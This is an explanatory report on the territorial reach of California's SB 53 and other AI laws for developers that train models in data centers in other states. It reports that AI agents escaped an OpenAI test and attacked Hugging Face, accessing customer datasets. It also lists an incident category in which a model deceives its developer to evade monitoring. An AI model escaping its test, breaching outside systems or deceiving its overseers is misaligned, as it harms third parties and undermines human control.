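# How far California's AI rules reach when a developer's compute and subsidiaries are elsewhere

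## What California regulates and why a developer has no single location

California regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models mainly through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Many of the leading developers have their head offices in California but train models on computers in other states, employ researchers abroad and sell to customers in most of the world. A state's laws do not automatically apply to everything a company does elsewhere, so whether a California rule applies must be determined separately for each activity.

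### Models, training runs and data centers

The AI models at issue each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. The weights are close to random at the start of training. The developer feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This process is called a training run. Further rounds of training usually follow, on more specialized data or with rewards for good answers, before the developer releases the model or uses it internally.

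A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training by the developer count toward the total. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, roughly the right order of magnitude for current AI chips, would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand of them working together would need about four months.

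Developers train frontier models in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips with the electricity, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine. An engineer in San Francisco can start, watch and stop a training run in Texas from a laptop, and the building may belong to another company that rents out its capacity. The finished model's weights are a file that the developer can copy to data centers in a dozen countries, so that the model runs close to its users. Unlike a car or a chemical plant, a frontier model can therefore be in many places at once.

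### Companies inside companies

"The developer" is often several companies as well. Each corporation is a separate legal person with its own property, contracts and debts. A parent company owns enough of a subsidiary to control it, but a duty that one of them owes is not ordinarily a duty of the other, and a court order has to bind a particular legal person. Google's parent, Alphabet, has its head office in Mountain View, California, while the group's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. When California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, the defendants were the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

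SB 53 determines whether a developer is "large" by combining its revenue with that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The duties, however, fall on the person that trained the model or began training it.

### The places a developer can be

To the question of where a developer is, a lawyer could give at least six answers.

A company's state of incorporation is where it filed the papers that created it. For many large American companies this is Delaware, where they may have no staff. The headquarters is where senior managers run the business, and it is usually what politicians mean by a company's location. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) put 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California,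 2025) and *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) repeat the figure, so all three probably rely on one old count. The figure counts companies by where they are based, not where their chips are, and most of the 32 probably do not train models on the scale that SB 53 covers.

Researchers may work at headquarters, in offices in other cities, for a foreign subsidiary or at home. The chips are in data centers, often in a different state from both the managers and the researchers. Users are wherever the developer sells.

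Harm can occur in yet another place. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint summarized by Xinhua, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. In an attack like this, the agents can run in one place while the servers they attack are in another and the owners of the datasets are elsewhere. None of these places has to be in California, although OpenAI's head office is.

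Legislators can attach a duty to any of these places. An older California law, summarized in the official digest of SB 53, requires developers to post documentation about their training data when they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians", so that duty depends on where the users are. By contrast, SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and deployment (making a model available to outsiders) do not include a location. The wording of these definitions does not settle whether the act covers everyone in the world who trains a large enough model or only those who do so inside California.

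### SB 53 and how it came about

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone that has trained or started to train a frontier model. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents to the same office, and refrain from punishing safety staff for raising concerns. Only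 the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a mechanism for shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom wrote in his veto message that it also covered "those providing the computing power". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that critics had objected to its know-your-customer rules for cloud computing services, which rent out computing capacity over the internet. Those provisions would have put some duties on the companies that run the data centers. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a California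 official who relies on it to learn about a training run in Texas has to get the information from the developer.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not object on geographic grounds. He sided with the bill's supporters on the state's role, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it was based on evidence.

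He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on any particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies, which know the technology best, would disclose how they manage its risks, and outsiders would get the means to check. The following month, Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 to match the report's recommendations, in the release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators later dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's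 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

In his signing statement, Newsom presented the act as a blueprint for other states, a way of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). It has had some success, with New York and Illinois adopting similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). This influence is separate from legal reach, because Texas can copy California's law without California having any power over Texas, but California needs some legal basis to regulate what a company does there.

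Developers also face California laws other than SB 53. The July attack on Hugging Face did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), which cited Politico. The likely reason is that the act's list of reportable incidents consists mostly of events that kill, injure or do damage on a catastrophic scale. The Attorney General instead sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses in general, and its public nuisance law. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. Development and testing are hard to assign to a single location because the people who direct them and the chips that carry them out can be in different states.

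The location of a developer's chips may soon matter more. In November 2026, the California governor's office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including independent testing through all stages of training and a state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not law. A developer can perform most of its present duties under SB 53 from an office in San Francisco, because they mostly involve writing, publishing and sending documents, but a shutdown order would apply to machines that may be in another state or country.

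### One company and three questions

Suppose a company headquartered in San Francisco trains a frontier model in a Texas data center and sells access to it worldwide. Its executives approve the training run and its engineers write the code in San Francisco, but the four-month run takes place in Texas. The company posts its safety documents on a public website. A customer in Germany builds a product on the model, and a malfunction injures someone in Ohio. Which of these acts can California regulate?

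To determine which of the developer's acts California's rules reach, we need to ask three questions about each act separately. The company being Californian is not enough to conclude that the rules reach all of them, and training cannot simply be excluded, because the decision to train came from San Francisco.

- **Does the statute cover the act?** This depends on what the legislature wrote and meant. The reader has to find the fact that brings the duty into play and then ask whether the legislature intended the rule to govern conduct outside the state. Courts start from a presumption that it did not.
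- **May the state constitutionally cover it?** A legislature can write a rule that goes further than the US Constitution allows. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this some limits on what a single state may do to that commerce.
- **Can the state enforce the rule?** Even a valid rule that plainly applies is of little use unless a court has power over the defendant and the state can obtain the evidence and collect the penalty.

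If the developer is a corporate group, each question applies separately to each company in it. The answers for a London subsidiary that refines the model may differ from those for its parent in San Francisco.

Coverage and enforcement are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse when a developer is headquartered in California. California courts can generally hear claims against such a company, even over things it did in Texas. But the power to hear a case does not decide which law governs the facts. A judge in San Francisco could take the case and then hold that the California rule never applied to a training run in Texas.

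A large foreign laboratory with no office, staff or bank account in California might release a frontier model to Californians over the internet without the report that SB 53 requires. The act may well cover that release, and the Constitution may well allow it to. But the Attorney General could win a judgment and find no assets in the state to collect it from.

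## Listing where a developer's work is done and which company does it

An inventory of a developer's work has a line for each activity, such as research, the main training run, later rounds of training, release and sales. Each line should record where and when the activity happened, which companies were involved and how we know. The company that trains a model may not own the chips, and a third company may own the building, so a line often has to name several companies.

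The table covers five developers and lists only their best-known research offices. The sites and capacities come from the research group Epoch AI, which tracked 99 AI data centers worldwide at the end of November 2026. Capacity means IT power, the electricity available to the computers and their network, excluding cooling.

| Developer | Headquarters | State of incorporation (2025) | Research offices | Large site | Chip owner | Chip users |
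|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Delaware | San Francisco, London | Abilene, Texas (824 MW) | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Delaware | San Francisco, London, Zurich | New Carlisle, Indiana (1,037 MW) | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Google | Mountain View | Delaware | Mountain View, London | Papillion, Nebraska (237 MW) | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| Meta | Menlo Park | Delaware | Menlo Park, New York, Paris | Prometheus, Ohio (676 MW) | Meta | Meta |
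| SpaceXAI | Palo Alto | Texas (its parent, SpaceX) | Palo Alto | Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee (1,246 MW) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

All five companies have their headquarters in California, and the five sites are in other states. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is SpaceX's AI division, and Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives its headquarters as Palo Alto. Papillion is an example of a Google site and may not be the company's largest today, although it was the largest AI data center in Epoch's records in August 2024. The other four sites are the four largest that Epoch now lists.

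### How Epoch estimates capacity

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Their chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements and permits, then study high-resolution images of it. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so this gives the IT power:

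IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and used the model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. Converting the cooling water flow listed in the building's permit to megawatts gave almost the same number.

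Permits also provide facts that a photograph cannot. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a builder normally needs an air quality permit. The application can show the number and size of the generators, the building plans, and the facility's address and owner.

The researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying in the previous quarter. They express the total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (an older model) that would match the site's performance. They estimate Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100 equivalents.

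Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or roughly 480 to 950 MW for a site like Prometheus. It has more evidence for some sites, such as Abilene, where six sources put total power at 139 to 190 MW per building and Epoch settled on 147 MW. It has also made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it at first mistook the type of cooling and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW), or 1,500 MW, for one building.

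None of these errors moves a site across a state line, and for our purposes the location matters more than the exact capacity.

### How many of the sites are in California

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites on Epoch's list, the most of any state. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. California is not among these top five states, so it can have at most four sites.

Probably none of the sites in Epoch's records are in California. Globaia (2026) published a copy of the records from early September. Of the 49 sites with the smallest planned capacity, 42 are in the United States, spread over 23 states, and none is in California. The remaining sites are larger, and California has almost nowhere to put them. A state rule requires backup generation above 100 MW to be certified as a power plant. Begert reports in *The other anti-data center movement*, a 2026 Los Angeles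 Times article, that no data center now operating in California is big enough to need this certification.

Epoch estimates that the list covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and that it misses many sites under 100 MW. Most of California's data centers are below that size.

A site that small can still train a frontier model. Epoch estimates that Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has 80 MW of IT power and the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s. With efficient cooling, the whole site would draw just under 100 MW. If its chips ran at a third of their theoretical peak, they would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. The largest clusters are outside California, but a developer may still have trained a frontier model inside the state.

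### Why developers build elsewhere

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that the location of a large AI data center depends largely on electricity and little on distance from users. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Training involves no outside users. A company can therefore keep its researchers in San Francisco and put its chips wherever it can get power quickly and cheaply.

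California is a poor place to look for a developer's compute. Industrial electricity there costs more than twice the national average, Begert reported, and some finished buildings in Silicon Valley stand empty because they cannot get a grid connection. Government Technology's *Silicon Valley’s AI Boom Hits a Wall*, a San Francisco Chronicle story from 2025, described a four-story data center in Santa Clara begun six years earlier. The city's utility was not due to finish the $450 million upgrade needed to power it until 2028. A second empty building nearby was expected to get power in 2027. By contrast, SpaceXAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine.

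Texas has low electricity prices, plenty of land and a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year, according to Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers*. California offers data centers no tax breaks. Texas and parts of the Midwest also have natural gas, so builders can put a power plant on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven sites in Stargate, a $500 billion data center project for OpenAI, will have such plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

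California has many data centers, but it lags in their size and in planned construction. Begert cites a Pew Research Center count of 277 in operation, more than the 212 that Axios gives for Texas in 2024, although the two counts may use different definitions. California had 51 more planned, while companies had announced 651 in Texas. In June 2025 the entire Silicon Valley market, which serves every kind of computing, had 484.4 MW of capacity, less than half of what Colossus 2 alone has now.

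Begert also cites a San Francisco Chronicle analysis in which California's share of national data center power demand falls from about 5% to 1% if companies build as planned. Exceptions include a planned 417 MW facility in Santa Clara. If it opens and an AI developer rents it, the inventory will need to list California as a training location.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI records which company owns the AI hardware and which AI developers use it. A third company may own the building. At Abilene, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the data center, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Under the plan for the seven Stargate sites, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, would own the hardware in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio. Oracle would own the hardware at the other sites, which are in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. OpenAI may therefore come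 to train models in five states on hardware it does not own.

Developers rent compute because it is quicker and spreads the cost. Epoch estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, two-thirds of it for computers and networking. A cloud company such as Oracle or Amazon can pay that up front and charge the developer over many years.

Anthropic's computing is especially scattered. It uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle. It also rents from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and in May 2026 signed an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It shares the newer Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Anthropic's Lake Mariner site in New York State grew from 42 to 210 MW at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers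 updates*. Another site, in Texas, is due to open around the end of the year with chips that Epoch lists as owned by Cipher Mining.

For SB 53, the company using the chips matters most, because the act's duties fall on whoever trained the model. Amazon does not become the developer of Anthropic's models by owning the chips. But the chips' owner or the building's operator may hold evidence such as records of power use and of who had access to the machines, and may be the only company that can physically switch them off. An inventory that names only the developer leaves out the company a state would have to ask for that evidence or for a shutdown.

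The user is also harder to identify than the owner. Epoch names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its records but a user for only 71, and marks each entry as confident, likely or speculative. It lists OpenAI as a user of data centers that the cloud company CoreWeave runs in Georgia, North Carolina, Virginia and Oklahoma, but marks each of those entries as speculative. Owner entries can be speculative too, as when Epoch listed Meta in late October as both owner and user of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and marked both as speculative. The inventory should include these labels, because a speculative entry is reason to ask the company about the site but not enough to say that it broke a rule.

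### Sites abroad and runs spread over several sites

Most of the largest known sites are American, but Californian developers probably use chips abroad too. Google has an 88 MW data center at Waltham Cross, north of London, and Epoch speculatively lists Google DeepMind as its user. At a third of peak speed, the chips there could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Google could therefore, in principle, train a frontier model with the engineers, the subsidiary and the chips all in England. Epoch also lists a 42 MW CoreWeave building in Norway, speculatively naming OpenAI as a user.

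A single training run can also use chips in several places. The developer then has to keep copies of the model synchronized as data travels between sites, and each extra site adds more things that can fail. Before the first gigawatt site opened, Epoch's researchers guessed that training in one place would remain the norm for about two years, because individual sites were growing fast enough. They considered this far from certain, since spreading out a run lets a developer use spare power wherever it exists. SpaceX had planned to use Colossus 1 as part of a group of data centers, but delays in moving data and mismatched hardware hindered the plan, Asianet Newsable reported. SpaceX then leased the site to Anthropic.

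Even a single "site" may span more than one jurisdiction. Epoch groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, if they share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Such a group can cross a state line. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but SpaceXAI put gas turbines to power it just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Regulators in Tennessee and Mississippi could each claim authority over part of the same training run.

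A developer might also train a model in stages, doing the main run in Texas and later rounds on a smaller cluster elsewhere. The later rounds also count toward SB 53's threshold. The inventory should list each stage separately, even when the public knows the result as one model.

### Linking a model to a site

The largest gap in the evidence is that developers seldom disclose where they trained a particular model. Contracts for computing capacity are often secret, and even a confirmed user of a data center may be doing something other than training there. The same chips can run experiments, train a new model or answer customers' questions, and overhead images don't show which. For example, it is well established that OpenAI uses the Abilene site, but this doesn't show that it trained any particular model there.

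Dates can help rule out sites where a model might have been trained. Epoch assumes that Anthropic began using Colossus 1 around June 2026, so a model that Anthropic finished training in April was almost certainly not trained there. Abilene had about 200 MW of IT power running in April 2026 and 824 MW by November, which limits the size of any training run there in the spring. The inventory should therefore record when each building opened as well as the site's present capacity.

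Capacity rules out much less, because a developer could have trained a model just over the frontier threshold at practically any site on the list. At a third of peak speed, Colossus 2 could pass the threshold in a little over a day, while the smallest site in the September records, a SpaceXAI cluster in Atlanta with 17 MW of IT power, would need about five months. Capacity rules out small sites only for the largest runs, which would take too long there.

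Satellite images cannot show whether the engineers who ran the training worked in San Francisco or London, which company employed them, or who approved the run. Job advertisements, office announcements and the affiliations on research papers can suggest where a team works, but a state that needs certainty would have to get it from the company's own records.

Until then, the most accurate entry is often a list of candidates. For an OpenAI model from the fall of 2026, the training entry might list one or more of these sites: Abilene, where OpenAI is a confirmed user; Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, or CoreWeave's in Denton, Texas, where it is a likely user; and Norway, which is speculative. For a question about California law, it may not matter which of the American sites is right, because all three are in other states. The uncertainty matters when a candidate is in California,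 where the case for applying the state's law is strongest, or in a foreign country, where evidence may be harder to get.

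## Finding the fact that triggers each California duty

An inventory shows what a developer did and where. To see which California duties follow, we also need each duty's trigger, the fact that makes the duty apply. If SB 53's trigger were training a model on chips in California, a developer could avoid the act by training in Texas, and most large developers already train outside California.

Replacing each defined term in the sentence that creates a duty with its definition shows what triggers the duty. The result describes a person, an act and sometimes a place. Under SB 53, for example, a "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report before or while "deploying" a new frontier model. With the definitions filled in, anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report by the time they make a new model of that size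 available to an outsider. That sentence mentions no place, so it applies the same way to a company in San Francisco, Austin or Paris.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Every duty that SB 53 puts on companies applies only if they are frontier developers. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The definition does not require a headquarters, a data center, a customer or any business in California.

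Because intention is enough, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. A company that starts a run in Texas and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations qualifies immediately, even if it abandons the run in the second week. The status also has no end date, so a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and then moved all its chips abroad is still a frontier developer.

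Dividing the work between sites doesn't keep a model below the threshold either, because all of the developer's training of that model counts, wherever the chips are. If a developer performs 6 × 10^25 operations in Texas and another 5 × 10^25 in Norway, each part is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it.

The heavier duties depend on the $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers, and the act does not require any of that revenue to come from California.

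By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the act will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. The required considerations do not include location. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting the act into practice, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces.

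### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. Being a large frontier developer is enough to trigger the duties to write and publish. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

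The duty to comply differs because its content depends on what the company promised. If a framework requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, a technician in Abilene who copies them without that approval breaches it in Texas. The act still allows a penalty, because it applies when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for breaches in other states. The location of the chips matters here only because it is where the breach happened and where the evidence is.

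A framework that covered only a developer's California sites would probably not satisfy the act, which requires the framework to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and does not exclude models the company trained or stored elsewhere.

### Release and internal use

The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. One customer anywhere is enough, so the report is still due if the developer sells the model only to German companies. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, wherever they are.

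The basic report includes the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

A developer that keeps a model in-house avoids the release report, but a large frontier developer must still send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

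On a close reading, the duty to send a summary is triggered by the risk assessment rather than by internal use itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), large developers must conduct risk assessments. For internal use, the law requires this indirectly, since the framework must describe how the company assesses the risk and the company must follow its framework. A developer that promised quarterly assessments in its framework and skipped them would have no summary to send, but it would have broken the framework.

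The act does not define internal use or limit it to a particular place. If researchers in London used an unreleased model on chips in Norway and the company assessed the catastrophic risk of that use, the company would have to submit the summary. This duty's only connection to California is that the office receiving the summary is there.

### Incidents

A frontier developer of any size has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

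- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

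None of the four kinds of incident depends on where the model ran, where the victims were or where the developer's staff found out. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the July attack on Hugging Face to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The result would have been the same if every server involved had been in California. The first three kinds all require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth comes closest because nobody has to be hurt, but it requires both deception of the developer and an increase in catastrophic risk. Escaping from a test and breaking into another company's systems does not by itself amount to deceiving the developer.

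The timing of an incident may matter more than its location. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through its training run may not be one yet. But the act defines a frontier developer to include a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count as one from the start. It is unclear whether a developer has to report an incident in the second week of a four-month run.

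OpenAI has asked California to extend the act to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. What the model does would again trigger the duty, so a developer could not avoid it by moving the training run.

A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". The right agency can depend on where the danger is. If a model running in Memphis put people there at risk, the developer might have to notify authorities in Tennessee. This is the only reporting duty where moving the compute could change what the developer has to do, though it would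 still have to notify an authority.

### False statements and staff who raise concerns

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

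The company's statement triggers this duty. The act does not specify a place, audience or medium for the statement, so a false claim at a conference in London fits the wording as well as one on the company's website. The location of the chips would matter only if the statement was about them. For example, a claim that every data center holding the model had armed guards might be false because one site in Ohio had none.

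SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The trigger is either the retaliation or a contract or policy that prevents these disclosures.

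This part of the act does mention places. A developer can meet its duty to inform these employees of their rights by posting a notice in "any workplace" it maintains, which read literally includes an office in London. An employee who wants an urgent court order can go to the superior court, California's trial court, in a county where the violation occurred or where the person accused of it lives or does business. This court rule determines which court an employee can use without limiting which employees the act protects, and moving chips to another state would change neither.

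### Rules with a place in the trigger

Other California rules have triggers tied to a location. AB 2013, the law on documenting training data, applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022, according to the official digest of SB 53. Making a system "publicly available to Californians for use" triggers the duty, and a substantial modification triggers it again.

Either AB 2013 or SB 53 can therefore apply to a model when the other does not. SB 53 requires a release report for a frontier model sold only to German companies, but AB 2013 requires no documentation for it. A small chatbot that anyone in California can use needs AB 2013 documentation but falls far below SB 53's threshold. To avoid AB 2013, a developer would have to keep the system from Californians and give up a market of about 39 million people, because moving its chips or head office would not change whether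 the law applies.

Some rules depend on where the affected person lives. SB 446, signed in 2025, requires companies to notify California residents within 30 days of discovering a breach that probably exposed their personal data, according to Latham & Watkins. This duty applies wherever the servers are. Other rules depend on a relationship, such as employment. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 947, which Newsom signed in September 2026 and which restricts employers' reliance on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. A decision about a worker triggers this law, regardless of which data center ran the software.

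General consumer protection law has broader triggers. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts and practices and has no computing threshold, which is partly why the Attorney General could use it against OpenAI when SB 53 did not fit. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those under other laws. However, it can be difficult to decide where a business practice happens. If managers in San Francisco approve a risky test and chips in Texas run it, California can argue that the practice includes the approval, while the company can argue that the test took place in Texas.

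California's False Advertising Law covers misleading advertising to the public in California and misleading advertising sent from California to the public in any state. SB 53's ban on false statements has no such wording about place.

### Rules on data centers

Facility rules are the easiest to escape by moving compute. Building more than 100 MW of backup generation in California triggers the state's power plant certification rule. A developer that builds in Nevada has to meet Nevada's requirements instead, even if its head office is in San Francisco.

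The vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated data centers differently. The version that legislators sent to Newsom defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, connected by a fast data center network, that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second and could train AI. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to meet the definition. Meta's Sarpy County site, with the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s, would have been just below the threshold.

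The duties fell on the cluster's operator and applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. The bill separately required developers to be able to shut down their own models, which critics called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

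The bill's definition of a cluster did not specify a location either, so it extended to Oracle's machines in Abilene and Amazon's in Indiana. A bill limited to clusters in California would have reached few operators, if any, because no data center now operating there is big enough to need the power plant certification.

If a developer had switched from Amazon's chips to Oracle's, Oracle would have had to make the customer checks instead of Amazon. If the developer had switched to its own chips, no checks would have been required because there would have been no customer. But under SB 53, the developer owes the same duties whichever company owns the chips.

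### Can a developer move the target away?

In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel used "California Effect" to describe how other states end up following California's stricter standards, as they did with car emissions. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) examines how European Union rules spread in the same way and identifies five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, a preference for strict ones, products that are costly to split into separate versions, and "inelastic targets", which can't easily move to avoid regulation.

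The target is whatever the rule regulates, and it is inelastic if nobody can escape the rule by moving it. Hazardous waste is elastic, because a company can ship it to a country with laxer rules. Merchant ships are also elastic, because their owners can register them in another country. Consumers are inelastic, because a seller cannot move its Californian customers out of the state.

Bradford's conditions are meant to explain why companies follow a rule even where it does not legally apply. One of them, elasticity, also helps with the narrower question of whether moving an activity takes it outside a rule's wording.

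A developer can train an AI model in a data center outside California without moving its engineers. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Josephson thought that any rule depending on where a company built or trained a model would be easy to evade. He noted that Google and Meta already listed no data centers in California, and that researchers had found ways to spread a single training run over chips in many places. The data center records for 2026 support him on this point.

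But Josephson did not accept the conclusion. A rule can depend on a characteristic of the training that is the same wherever it happens, such as whether it uses 10^26 operations. A state could also bar large models from its market unless they have certain safeguards. He also suggested regulating training data. Developers have no reliable way to remove Californians' personal information from a huge dataset, so a rule about models trained on that information would apply whether the training took place in San Francisco, New York or London.

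SB 53's definition depends on the number of operations used to train a model. Going by the wording, Josephson's argument holds and the argument from easy relocation fails, because a developer that moves its chips, head office or researchers has still trained the model. However, while SB 53 allows the state to seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't publish its report, it does not bar the model from sale in California.

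Josephson still gave a rule based on computing power only about a 20% chance of producing a California Effect, compared with about 80% for a rule based on training data. One reason was that he searched for serious public discussion of regulating models by size and found none. California enacted SB 53 three years later, so that reason no longer applies.

His other reason was that a company could save a copy of the model partway through training, sell this weaker version in California and sell the full one elsewhere. SB 53 largely closes off this option. Suppose a developer sells Californians a copy saved after 9 × 10^25 operations and sells everyone else the finished model, trained with 2 × 10^26. The weaker copy is not a frontier model and needs no report. But training the finished model makes the company a frontier developer, and selling that model to anyone counts as deploying it, so the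 company owes the same report as if it had sold the finished model in California.

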